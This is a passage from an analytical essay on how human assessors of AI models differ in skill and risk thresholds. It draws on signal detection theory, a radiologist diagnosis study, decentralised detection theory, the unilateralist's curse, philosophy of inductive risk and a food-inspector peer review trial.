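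With enough cases whose true answers are known, one can calculate an assessor's skill (d′) and cut-off from their results. Let z be the function that turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Then d′ = z(share of dangerous models restricted) − z(share of safe models restricted). The less skilled assessor in the first example restricts 69% of the dangerous models and 31% of the safe ones, so d′ = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The cut-off is −z(share of safe models restricted), or 0.5.

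One can't work out the cost ratio from these two numbers, because β also depends on how common the assessor thinks danger is. An assessor who believes 10% of models are dangerous and has a cost ratio of 9 will use the same cut-off as an equally skilled assessor who believes 1% are dangerous and has a cost ratio of 99. Currie and colleagues' model has the same ambiguity, because a doctor's beliefs about the patients and view of the treatment's benefits both affect the cut-off. To find out whether a low cut-off comes from an assessor's beliefs or their cost ratio, one has to ask the assessors how common they think danger is or give them all the same figure to start from.

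### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) separated skill from values in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using records from the US Veterans Health Administration. They analysed about 4.7 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read for emergency departments between 1999 and 2015. The radiologists decided whether to diagnose pneumonia, and a diagnosis normally led to antibiotics. The researchers counted a miss when a patient went home without the diagnosis but received it within 10 days.

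The radiologists read different patients' X-rays, so the comparison depends on how the hospitals assigned them. Hospitals typically gave each X-ray to whoever was on call, so patients who came to the same place at similar times got a radiologist largely by chance. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Over many patients, each radiologist should have seen about the same mix of sick and healthy people as colleagues working at the same place and time.

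Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would have raised the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The share of all patients who went home with undiagnosed pneumonia was 0.2% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% for one at the 90th.

If all the radiologists had been equally skilled, every 100 extra diagnoses would have prevented between 0 and 100 misses, depending on how many of the extra patients had pneumonia. But Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, about 29 more for every 100 extra diagnoses. A difference in values can't produce that pattern among equally skilled people. The same pattern appears in the 9 to 1 row of the table, where the less skilled assessor restricts more and misses more.

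Chan and colleagues then fitted a model much like the one above, measuring skill by the correlation between a radiologist's reading and the patient's true condition. The correlation averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, the radiologists acted as if a miss was 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. This ratio ranged only from 5.6 to 7.9, which implies thresholds for action between about 11% and 15%.

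In a simulation that gave everyone average skill, the spread (standard deviation) of diagnosis rates shrank by 39% and that of miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the average cost ratio instead reduced the spread of diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on that of miss rates. Because these are reductions in standard deviation, the figures for skill and the cost ratio need not add up to 100%.

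The researchers also simulated what would happen if the hospitals imposed a uniform cut-off or improved the weaker radiologists' skill. In the table, each miss adds as much to total harm as 6.7 unnecessary diagnoses.

| Policy | Misses per 1,000 people with pneumonia | Unnecessary diagnoses per 1,000 people with pneumonia | Reduction in total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 194 | 1,268 | – |
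| Same cut-off for everyone | 200 | 1,232 | −0.2% |
| Best cut-off for each radiologist's skill | 192 | 1,271 | 0.4% |
| Raise the weakest quarter to the 25th percentile of skill | 175 | 1,239 | 5.9% |
| Raise the weaker half to the median | 153 | 1,169 | 14.4% |
| Raise the weakest three quarters to the 75th percentile | 125 | 1,049 | 26.5% |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that a uniform cut-off could make results worse by stopping less skilled radiologists from compensating for their weakness. But the estimated harm is 0.2% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a fairer reading is that uniformity made no detectable difference. Even a cut-off tailored perfectly to each radiologist's skill brought almost no improvement, probably because the radiologists already had similar values and adjusted their cut-offs to their own skill fairly well.

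That makes it risky to apply the result to people who disagree much more about values. In the simulations, a uniform cut-off did better than training the weakest quarter only when society's cost ratio was very different from the radiologists' own. Assessors of AI models could easily have cost ratios of 9 and 99, a far wider gap than 5.6 to 7.9. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training and doesn't show that any particular course would raise a radiologist's skill by that much.

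### Assumptions behind the radiologist study

The most obvious objection to the result is that some radiologists might have received sicker patients. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* points out that these radiologists would then have diagnosed more people and missed more cases even if they were as skilled as their colleagues. Chan and colleagues tested this with 77 variables describing the patients and their X-ray orders. The variables strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed many people or few. A small imbalance remained across all 104 hospital groups. It almost vanished in 44 groups with no sign that some radiologists got older patients than others, and the pattern was even stronger there, with 34 extra misses for every 100 extra diagnoses. Differences in how sick the patients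 were are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The study also depends on later diagnoses being a reasonable guide to earlier misses. Some patients with undiagnosed pneumonia may have gone to other hospitals, and some who returned may have fallen ill after the X-ray. The researchers estimated that 2.6% of the relevant patients without pneumonia developed it afterwards, and adjusted for this. They got similar results when they included only veterans who relied mainly on the Veterans Health Administration, and when they counted only misses serious enough for hospital admission.

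These two assumptions are nearly enough to show that skill varied, but the 39% figure requires more. The model also assumes that the readings follow bell curves, that all radiologists can be ranked on a single scale of skill, and that they know how skilled they are and choose the best cut-off accordingly. If a radiologist overestimates their own skill, the model counts the resulting mistake as a difference in values. It counts the effect of financial incentives the same way. "Skill" includes effort and how well the radiologist communicates with the treating doctor. Radiologists with higher estimated skill wrote shorter reports but spent more time on them.

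The 39% estimate was fairly stable. It ranged from just under 30% to just under 50% across the alternative analyses that adjusted for time and place, and was 44% in an earlier draft of the paper. The cost ratio was much less stable. Its average rose from 6.7 to 13 in the 44 best-balanced hospital groups, although the contribution of skill barely changed. The abstract of the final version, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), claims only that skill and preferences can be "partially identified". So the study is good evidence that skill mattered a great deal, but weaker evidence about exactly how these doctors weighed misses against false alarms.

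### What it takes to separate skill from values

To compare two assessors' skill, one needs to know which cases were really dangerous, at least for some of their decisions, and that neither assessor had harder cases. Giving both assessors the same cases or assigning cases at random ensures the second condition.

Cheyne and colleagues gave every midwife the same invented patients and decided the right answers themselves. In their design, half the patients had an average risk of around 60 out of 100 and should be transferred, while the other half averaged around 40 and should stay. The researchers could then calculate each midwife's skill and cut-off without waiting for real births. But skill here means agreement with the researchers' design, so a midwife who had good reasons to give one warning sign more weight than the design did would have appeared less skilled.

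Using real outcomes avoids this problem. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm to predict heart attacks and looked for patients whose doctors had departed from its predictions. These doctors may have made a mistake, or may have noticed something the algorithm lacked. The researchers used the patients' later outcomes to tell which was the case, and found that doctors were testing predictably low-risk patients who did not benefit.

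### Why agreement statistics can't do it

Organisations often check their assessors by measuring how much they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose Alice and Bob each assess the same 100 AI models. Alice restricts 20 and Bob restricts 30, including 15 that Alice also restricts. They agree on those 15 and on the 65 that neither restricts, so their observed agreement is 80%. If they had decided independently, they would have agreed on 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47.

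Now suppose that 10 of the models are dangerous. The table shows two possibilities, both of which fit the verdicts exactly.

| | Alice's misses | Alice's false alarms | Bob's misses | Bob's false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob has a lower cut-off | 3 | 13 | 2 | 22 |
| Bob is less skilled | 2 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

If Bob has a lower cut-off than Alice, he misses fewer dangerous models but raises more false alarms, and their d′ values are almost the same, at about 1.5 for him and 1.6 for her. If he is less skilled, he makes more errors of both kinds, and his d′ is about 0.6 compared with her 2.0. Kappa is 0.47 in both cases because its formula uses only their verdicts. No statistic calculated from the verdicts alone could distinguish the two cases.

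The same gap affects comparisons of how often people raise concerns. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, residents suspected pneumonia in the right side of the chest significantly more often than board-certified radiologists did. That could reflect caution, inexperience or both.

Two assessors can have a low kappa even when their skill and cut-off are the same. If both have d′ = 2 and a cut-off of 1, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 73% of models when 10% are dangerous, which gives a kappa of only 0.24. Kappa can also be high when both assessors are wrong, because two people who rely on the same faulty test may agree perfectly and miss the same dangerous model.

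### Why rare catastrophes make this hard for AI

Chan and colleagues list three conditions for applying their method elsewhere. Cases must reach assessors roughly at random, assessors must aim to match each decision to the true state of the case, and evidence about that state must emerge after at least one of the possible decisions. Nobody assigns AI models to assessors at random, but several assessors can examine the same model, which would do just as well. The third condition is a much bigger obstacle because outcomes are lacking.

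If a company withholds a model, no one learns whether it would have caused a catastrophe. The radiologists' records had a similar gap, since antibiotics often made it impossible to tell whether a treated patient had really had pneumonia. But untreated patients who were ill usually came back, and the records contained roughly 100,000 apparent misses. By contrast, a dangerous AI model can be on the market for years without doing serious harm. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, an assessor who gave the model a 10% chance of being dangerous should lower that only to about 9.5% after a year without one.

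There are also too few models to compare miss rates reliably. If the assessors assessed separate sets, each would need about 125 dangerous models to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 16% and 31% at the usual 5% significance level. If one model in ten is dangerous, that means about 1,250 models each. Safe models are easier to find, so false-alarm rates are easier to measure, but a higher rate could come from either a lower cut-off or less skill.

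This distinction matters when developers and outside evaluators disagree. A developer's own staff may know more about a model than an evaluator with limited access, and so have a higher d′. If both consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the table of cost ratios implies that the evaluator should restrict more often because they know less. The developer might then call the evaluator overcautious, and the evaluator might call the developer reckless, even though they have the same values and the remedy is better access. But the developer may instead have a higher threshold because delays cost it money. Nobody could tell from their verdicts alone which explanation was right.

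Artificial test cases could help measure assessors' skill. A developer could train some copies of a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, leave other copies without it, and ask assessors to identify the dangerous ones without telling them how many there are. This would reveal their misses and false alarms within weeks. But it would measure only how well they find a planted ability, which may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. It would also reveal little about their skill in judging whether anyone would use the ability to do harm. Assessors could also record predictions about real models, such as whether users will get past a safeguard within six months, and check them later.

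Thresholds are easier to measure than skill, because measuring them doesn't require outcomes. An organisation could state the risk of an imagined release and ask each assessor whether to restrict it, as the survey of Canadian physicians did for brain scans. If two assessors give the same answers but disagree about a real model, they are probably reading the evidence differently.

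## Should every assessor use the same threshold?

Assessors who advise on the same decision for the same people have good reason to share a threshold for action, because a miss or a false alarm does the same harm whichever assessor makes it. But the strength of evidence at which each should say "restrict" can differ, because it depends on the rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. An assessor who can block a release alone should require stronger evidence than one whose objection counts only if everyone else objects too.

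### Three assessors and three combining rules

Suppose three equally skilled assessors examine the same AI models. Each restricts 10% of the safe models (false alarms) and fails to restrict 20% of the dangerous ones (misses). Their errors are independent given whether a model is safe or dangerous, so if one assessor misses a dangerous model, the others are no more likely to miss it.

If any one assessor can restrict a model, the group misses a dangerous model only when all three assessors miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But it restricts a safe model whenever at least one assessor raises a false alarm, which happens 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. If restriction requires unanimity, the group restricts a safe model only when all three raise a false alarm (0.1³ = 0.1%), but it misses a dangerous one whenever at least one assessor does (1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%). If restriction requires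 a majority, the group errs when at least two assessors do, which gives a false alarm rate of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% and a miss rate of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

Gül and Zoubir, in *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing*, give the general formulas for any number of assessors and votes. They also prove that, under majority voting, adding a fourth assessor to these three and tossing a coin to break ties would leave both error rates unchanged.

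The comparison so far is unfair because the assessors kept the same cut-off under every rule. Engineers usually fix the group's false-alarm rate and look for the rules that minimise its misses, as Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*. Suppose the group may raise false alarms on 10% of safe models. In signal detection theory, the three assessors have a d′ of about 2.12 and started with a cut-off of 1.28. If any one of them can restrict, each may raise false alarms on only 3.5% of safe models, because 1 − 0.965³ is about 10%. That requires a cut-off of 1.82, at which each assessor misses 38% of dangerous models and all three miss 5.5% (0.38³). The table gives the same calculation for the other rules.

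| Who must say "restrict" | Joint false alarms and misses at the original cut-off | New cut-off | Each assessor's false alarms and misses at the new cut-off | Joint misses with joint false alarms at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 27.1% and 0.8% | 1.82 | 3.5% and 38% | 5.5% |
| A majority | 2.8% and 10.4% | 0.86 | 19.6% and 10.3% | 2.9% |
| All three | 0.1% and 48.8% | 0.09 | 46% and 2.1% | 6.2% |

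A single assessor with a 10% false-alarm rate misses 20% of dangerous models, so every rule now does much better than one assessor alone. The majority rule does best, but the rules differ far less than they did at the original cut-off, where the joint miss rate ranged from 0.8% to 48.8%.

An assessor who restricts 46% of safe models would look absurdly cautious if judged alone. In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis warns against reading the messages in such a system as each member's own decision, because the best messages for the group can be very poor individual decisions. Anyone who compares assessors' error rates therefore needs to know which rule was used to combine each assessor's judgment with the others'.

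### Taking the other verdicts into account

The cut-off should move this far, even though nobody's values have changed, because assessors should choose it with in mind the cases where their verdict affects the outcome. When any one of the three assessors can restrict a model, a vote to restrict changes the outcome only if the other two have cleared the model, which is evidence that it is safe. If all three must agree, the vote matters only when the other two have already voted to restrict, which is evidence of danger.

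Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that all three assessors consider a miss 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so they all have a 10% threshold for action. The next table shows the probability of danger, based on an assessor's own evidence, at which that assessor should say "restrict". It also shows the total harm per 1,000 models, counting a false alarm as 1 unit and a miss as 9.

| Who must say "restrict" | Probability of danger at which each should say "restrict" | Harm if everyone says it at 10% | Harm if everyone adjusts |
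| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 39% | 339 | 138 |
| A majority | 10% | 102 | 102 |
| All three | 1.9% | 339 | 138 |

With a single assessor, the harm would be 260 units. Three assessors who each follow the policy that would be best if they were alone therefore do worse than a single assessor would, whether any one of them can restrict or all must agree.

The 39% threshold for action is the same 10% threshold after allowing for the verdicts of the other two assessors. At 39%, the odds of danger are about 0.64 to 1. With the adjusted cut-offs, each of the other two clears 97% of safe models and about 41% of dangerous ones, so two clearances divide the odds by (0.97 / 0.405)², or about 5.7. That leaves odds of 0.11 to 1, or a probability of 10%. Under the majority rule, an assessor's vote matters when the other two have split, and their verdicts cancel out here because the assessors' false-alarm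 and miss rates happen to be equal at the best cut-off.

A group can also leave the cut-offs unchanged and choose a rule for combining votes that suits its threshold. With the original error rates of 10% and 20%, an assessor is 8 times as likely to vote to restrict a dangerous model as a safe one, and 4.5 times as likely to clear a safe model as a dangerous one. If 10% of models are dangerous, the probability of danger is about 0.1% when nobody votes to restrict, 4% after one such vote, 61% after two and 98% after three. A group with a threshold for action of 1% should therefore restrict after a single vote, while a group with a threshold of 10% should require two. Viswanathan and Varshney give a general version of this rule. The group weights each verdict by the error rates of the assessor who gave it, adds up the weighted verdicts and compares the total with a fixed number.

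All this assumes that the assessors agree about how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary restriction. If they don't, the combining rule determines whose values prevail. Suppose three assessors always estimate the same risk but have thresholds of 1%, 10% and 30%. If any one of them can restrict alone, the group will restrict when the estimate is above 1%. If a majority is required, it will restrict above 10%, and if all three must agree, above 30%. A group that picks a combining rule without discussing how bad a miss is will still be choosing a threshold, possibly without noticing.

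### Results from decentralised detection

Engineers developed the theory of decentralised detection for networks of radars and other sensors. Each sensor takes a reading and sends a short message, often just "yes" or "no", to a fusion centre that makes the final decision. Tsitsiklis credits Tenney and Sandell (1981) with the first study of the version in which the designer minimises an expected loss. They showed that if the sensors' readings are independent given the truth, it is optimal for each sensor to compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold.

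The proof holds everyone else's rule fixed. The expected cost of sending each message is then, up to a common factor, a straight-line function of the likelihood ratio. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the message with the lower expected cost changes at most once as the evidence of danger grows, and the sensor needs only one cut-off. Earlier proofs assumed that a best set of rules exists. Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, under some technical conditions on the readings.

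Identical sensors can do better with different cut-offs, even though they see evidence of the same quality. Tsitsiklis recounts an example from Tenney and Sandell in which two sensors each guess which of two hypotheses is true. The penalty is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong and some very large number if both are wrong. Making the sensors disagree then lowers the expected penalty, for example by having one lean heavily towards "yes" and the other towards "no", so that at least one of them is nearly always right. Tsitsiklis considers that penalty function somewhat artificial. It also scores the two guesses separately, whereas a group of assessors usually cares about its one joint decision.

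Sanjari and colleagues give a less contrived case, expanding an example from Tsitsiklis. In the terms used here, two assessors each see a reading of 1, 2 or 3. A safe model gives a 1 with probability 4/5 and a 2 with probability 1/5, and never gives a 3. A dangerous model gives each reading with probability 1/3. Half of the models are dangerous, both errors are equally bad, and the assessors can report only "safe" or "dangerous". A strict assessor reports "safe" only at 1, and a lenient one reports it at 1 or 2. In all three combinations below, the fusion centre does best by clearing a model only when both assessors report "safe".

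| Assessors | False alarms | Misses | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both strict | 36% | 11% | 53/225, or 23.6% |
| Both lenient | 0% | 44% | 2/9, or 22.2% |
| One of each | 20% | 22% | 19/90, or 21.1% |

A pair with one strict and one lenient assessor raises fewer false alarms than two strict assessors and misses less than two lenient ones. With only three possible readings, no shared cut-off in between could strike the same balance, which is probably much of why different rules do better here. When the evidence varies smoothly, a shared cut-off can take any value, and *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* (Irving and Tsitsiklis, 1992) shows that two sensors with independent, bell-shaped noise lose nothing by using the same rule.

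The advantage of different rules also disappears as the group grows. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies very large groups, and Sanjari and colleagues prove that infinitely many identical sensors have a best strategy in which they all follow the same rule, possibly with some randomisation. In a large group, the probability of a wrong joint decision shrinks exponentially with the number of members, so the best rules are those that make it shrink fastest. The speed is roughly an average of the members' contributions, each of which depends on that member's own rule, so the rule that contributes most for one member is best for everybody. By this measure, the same rule is also nearly optimal for a large but finite group.

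An AI model will probably have a handful of assessors at most, so the theorem about infinite groups doesn't settle whether they should share a cut-off. The numerical evidence is more useful. Tsitsiklis reports that groups using identical rules often perform as well as groups using different ones, or nearly as well, and that moderate changes to the cut-offs barely affect performance. In the example with three possible readings, the best identical rules were only about one percentage point worse than the mixed pair. Equally skilled assessors with the same role can therefore reasonably share a cut-off for simplicity, provided they choose it to suit their combining rule. This doesn't extend to assessors of unequal skill, because the best cut-off depends on d′. All these results assume that the designer knows how often safe and dangerous cases produce each reading, which nobody knows for frontier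 AI models.

### When assessors make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a strong assumption. Assessors of an AI model may run the same public tests, rely on the same information from the developer, or overlook the same way of getting past a safeguard.

Suppose, for example, that the three assessors rely on one shared test for half of all models, and so return the same verdict on those, right or wrong. They judge the other half independently, as before. Each assessor still has a 10% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, but the joint error rates are now halfway between those of an independent group and those of a single assessor.

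| Who must say "restrict" | False alarms if independent | False alarms if half shared | Misses if independent | Misses if half shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 27.1% | 18.6% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| A majority | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.1% | 48.8% | 34.4% |

Sharing a test for half the models makes misses 13 times as common, even though any one assessor can restrict. If the assessors shared a test for only one model in ten, the group would still miss 2.7% of dangerous models, more than three times the original figure. Recruiting more assessors who use the same test would not help much, because the test would still miss 20% of the dangerous models in the half where it is used. Joint misses could therefore never fall below 10% of all dangerous models, and each new assessor would add false alarms in the other half.

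Shared errors also change how much an assessor should defer to the others. Two independent clearances were strong evidence of safety, so an assessor who could restrict alone was right to wait for 39%. If both clearances came from a test the assessor had already seen, they would add nothing, and the assessor should restrict at 10%, as a sole assessor would.

Correlation can even make a simple cut-off the wrong kind of rule. Tsitsiklis imagines two sensors that always see the same reading, from 1 to 4. Each can send one of two messages to a fusion centre, which also has some evidence of its own. If one sensor reports whether the reading is above 2 and the other whether it is even, the centre can work out the exact reading. If both have to use cut-offs, they can divide the readings into at most three groups, so the centre can't tell all four apart. An assessor shouldn't call for restriction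 at 2 and 4 but not at 3, but the example suggests that two assessors who see the same evidence about an AI model would be more useful if they answered different questions about it. One might study whether the model has a dangerous ability and the other whether its safeguards would hold.

Correlated readings also make the best rules much harder to find. Tsitsiklis reports that the problem is NP-complete for two sensors, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. A group of assessors whose errors overlap to an unknown degree can't expect to calculate its ideal cut-offs. It would probably gain more from making its members' tests less alike.

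### When one assessor can act alone

A combining rule can exist even if nobody chose it. Suppose five companies have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability, and each decides for itself whether to release its own. The public is exposed as soon as one company releases its model, so a restriction works only if all five companies adopt it. If each company independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger, the chance that at least one will release its model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

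Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people could each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific finding. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic person, who is also the most likely to have overestimated its value. The more people are able to act, the more likely it is that someone will act when they shouldn't.

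"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" discusses remedies including sharing evidence before acting, treating others' inaction as evidence, and deferring to the group. Under its principle of conformity, people should be less ready to act alone than their own estimates would suggest. This applies to blocking a joint project as well as to starting one. When any one assessor can block a release, the most pessimistic assessor decides. If five independent assessors each wrongly block 10% of safe models, together they would block 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of safe models.

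The adjustment therefore makes release less likely when only one company wants it, and makes a block less likely when only one assessor wants it. The company should ask what its rivals have seen, and the assessor should ask why the others are satisfied. In both cases, the others may know nothing relevant. A rival may have held back because its product wasn't finished, and another assessor may have cleared the model without running the test that revealed the problem. A dissenter with evidence the others lack should show it to them before deferring. A mistaken block is less worrying if the group can lift it later.

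*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses the same trade-off for investment projects. It compares a hierarchy, in which a project has to pass every evaluator in turn, with a polyarchy, in which a project rejected by one evaluator can still go ahead if another accepts it. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

With two of the assessors from the earlier example, screening in series releases 81% of safe models and 4% of dangerous ones. Screening in parallel releases 99% of safe models and 36% of dangerous ones. If 10% of models are dangerous, series is better when a miss is more than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% are dangerous, a miss has to be more than about 56 times as bad, because almost all the additional models that series screening blocks are safe.

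Under this arrangement, the second assessor's starting risk also depends on the first assessor's decision. Of the models that the first assessor has cleared, 2.4% are dangerous, compared with 47% of those it has restricted. A second assessor with a threshold for action of 10% should therefore need strong evidence to restrict a cleared model or to release a restricted one. A regulator that gave both reviewers the same test score as a cut-off would treat 2.4% and 47% as the same starting risk.

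### Should assessors have thresholds at all?

An assessor who says "restrict" or "do not restrict" has to apply a threshold, and the threshold depends on values. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether experts should make that kind of judgement.

Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid making ethical judgements, even when they don't notice making them. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. That decision is partly ethical, because how strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a scientist should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt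 buckles is not defective, because an error about the drug could kill people.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the choice of action to whoever has to act. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes. How sure someone needs to be that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus depends on whether the batch is meant for children or for animals. The harm from being wrong differs between the two uses, so a scientist cannot use it to set one standard of acceptance.

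That argument applies closely to AI models. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model could guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon. That estimate may be relevant to whether to publish the weights, sell access to vetted companies, or let the developer's own staff use the model. Because these decisions call for different thresholds, the probability would be useful for all three, while a bare verdict of "too dangerous" would be wrong for some of them.

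Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 5% has to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is 5%, and so faces the same question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a claim about that confidence. This seems right, since a person can be 5% confident without first settling whether they are. But publishing a number also requires someone to decide when to stop testing and which figure to report.

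Later critics found value judgements at earlier stages of the work, which reporting a probability at the end doesn't remove. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. Whoever classifies a borderline slide is trading false alarms against misses, and the final probability depends on how they make that trade. Evaluators of AI models face similar choices when they decide how many attempts to give a model at a task, or whether a half-correct set of instructions counts as a success.

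Katie Steele (2012) pointed out in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* that experts often have to report their beliefs in less detail than they hold them, for example on a fixed scale of likelihoods. An expert whose estimate falls between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" has to choose one, and it matters which mistake would be worse. Gregor Betz (2013), in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, held that experts can avoid such choices by hedging until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt. This sometimes works, but an assessor who says only that the risk is between 1% and 60% doesn't help someone with a threshold of 10%.

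The critics are right that a probability is never free of values, but a weaker form of Jeffrey's advice still holds. An assessor who reports an estimate and explains how they treated borderline results leaves far more of the decision open than one who reports only a verdict. If the assessor publishes a cost ratio of 9, a reader who disagrees can substitute 99, but a reader given only a verdict can't. Some assessors can't stop at an estimate, though. A midwife with a patient in labour has to either transfer her or keep her.

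### What a verdict leaves out

Probabilities also carry more information than verdicts. Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous and that three assessors examine one of them, each with a threshold for action of 10%. Each finds separate evidence that raises the probability of danger to 9%, and so reports "do not restrict". The group would release the model under any of the three combining rules. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds of danger by about 4.8. If the three pieces are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 114, which raises the probability from 2% to 70%.

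The same loss appears in the example with joint false alarms fixed at 10%. The group missed 2.9% of dangerous models under the best of the three combining rules. If the assessors passed on their full readings, their combined d′ would rise by a factor of √3, from 2.12 to 3.68, and they would miss 0.8%. Tsitsiklis notes that likelihoods contain everything the fusion centre needs from each sensor. Anyone who knows what an assessor believed beforehand can work out the likelihood ratio from the probability the assessor reports. The reports don't have to be very precise. In some of the numerical experiments Tsitsiklis cites, a centre that received one of four or five possible messages from each sensor performed almost as well as one that saw all the evidence. An assessor who can't defend the difference between 8% and 9% could still use a five-point scale with defined probabilities.

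Whoever receives the estimates has to know how much the evidence behind them overlaps. If the three assessors had all read the same test report, their three estimates of 9% would count as one piece of evidence, and the risk would still be 9%. Averaging the estimates would be right in that case, but badly wrong if the evidence was independent. The estimates also have to be reliable. If they were as scattered as those of the Paris hospital staff, combining them by formula could make the recipient confident in a wrong answer.

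Assessors may also distort their estimates to get the decision they want. An assessor who believes the risk is 5% and would restrict at 1% has a reason to report 12% to a body that restricts at 10%. An assessor who shares the body's threshold has no such reason, so it is worth seeking agreement on a threshold for action even among assessors who report only probabilities.

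## Do training, peer review and structured judgement bring assessors together?

Several methods can make assessors agree more often, but there is usually better evidence that they change decisions than that they make them more accurate. In the Seattle and King County health department, peer review made food inspectors more consistent, mainly because lenient inspectors became stricter, while a checklist made no detectable difference. Structured methods can improve risk estimates, but experts on AI risk have continued to disagree widely even after long discussions.

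### Peer review among food inspectors

Public Health – Seattle & King County inspects about 11,000 food businesses. Becky Elias, who managed its food programme, told Stanford Lawyer that restaurant staff often object that "the last inspector didn't do it like that", which can make inspectors doubt one another.

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial of peer review in the department. Half of the inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting restaurants with a randomly selected colleague, while the other half worked as before. The inspectors in each pair took turns leading the visit, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. The pairs visited only full-service establishments outside both inspectors' usual areas (Elias, 2017, *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*).

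The pairs disagreed in 60% of inspections, although they had just seen the same kitchen. That figure depends partly on how many items they could disagree on. The department's form has roughly 50, about half of them serious. If a pair had an independent 3.6% chance of disagreeing on each of 25 serious items, they would disagree on at least one in 60% of visits (1 − 0.964²⁵). Most items are rarely violated, so a 3.6% disagreement rate is still high, but the two inspectors would have agreed on the great majority of items.

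Many of the disagreements were about the rules. Ho and Elias (2019) write in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that inspectors cited major items differently even when they agreed on the food risks. For example, sanitiser left on a surface that touches food could count as adulterated food or as cross-contamination. In other cases, inspectors disagreed about whether there was a violation at all, as when two of them watched the same restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs. Ho adds that they disagreed about how large some risks were.

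The department used these results to choose topics for weekly meetings. Elias describes one exercise on food that a kitchen may keep at room temperature for up to four hours. The inspectors went through the five conditions for doing this and decided how much discretion they had on each. They had no discretion over whether the kitchen threw the food away in time, but some over how much detail its written procedures needed. They then applied these decisions to short cases. A kitchen that marked its cooked meat with a discard time but couldn't find its written procedures could pass on a first offence, with a note to check again at the next visit. A kitchen with lukewarm chicken, no procedures, no discard time and no known starting temperature could not pass.

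Ho analysed over 28,000 independent inspections by the two groups to see whether peer review changed how inspectors worked alone. Peer review increased the number of violations cited by 17% to 19% and "appeared to decrease variability across inspectors". The caution about variability is justified. The department had nearly 40 inspectors in 2005, so if it was a similar size during the trial, each group had only about 20, which is few for comparing the variability of two groups.

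Ho and Elias acknowledge that inspectors still varied substantially. The trial tested the paired visits and weekly meetings together, so we can't tell which mattered more. It took place in one department, and the comparison ended when the control group joined the programme. Ho accepts that the results may apply only to food safety and that peer review takes time and resources. Elias estimated that, with peer review, each inspector spent 189 hours a year on meetings, training and quality checks, up from 145. The extra 44 hours are about 2% of a working year.

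### Why more consistent inspectors may not be more accurate

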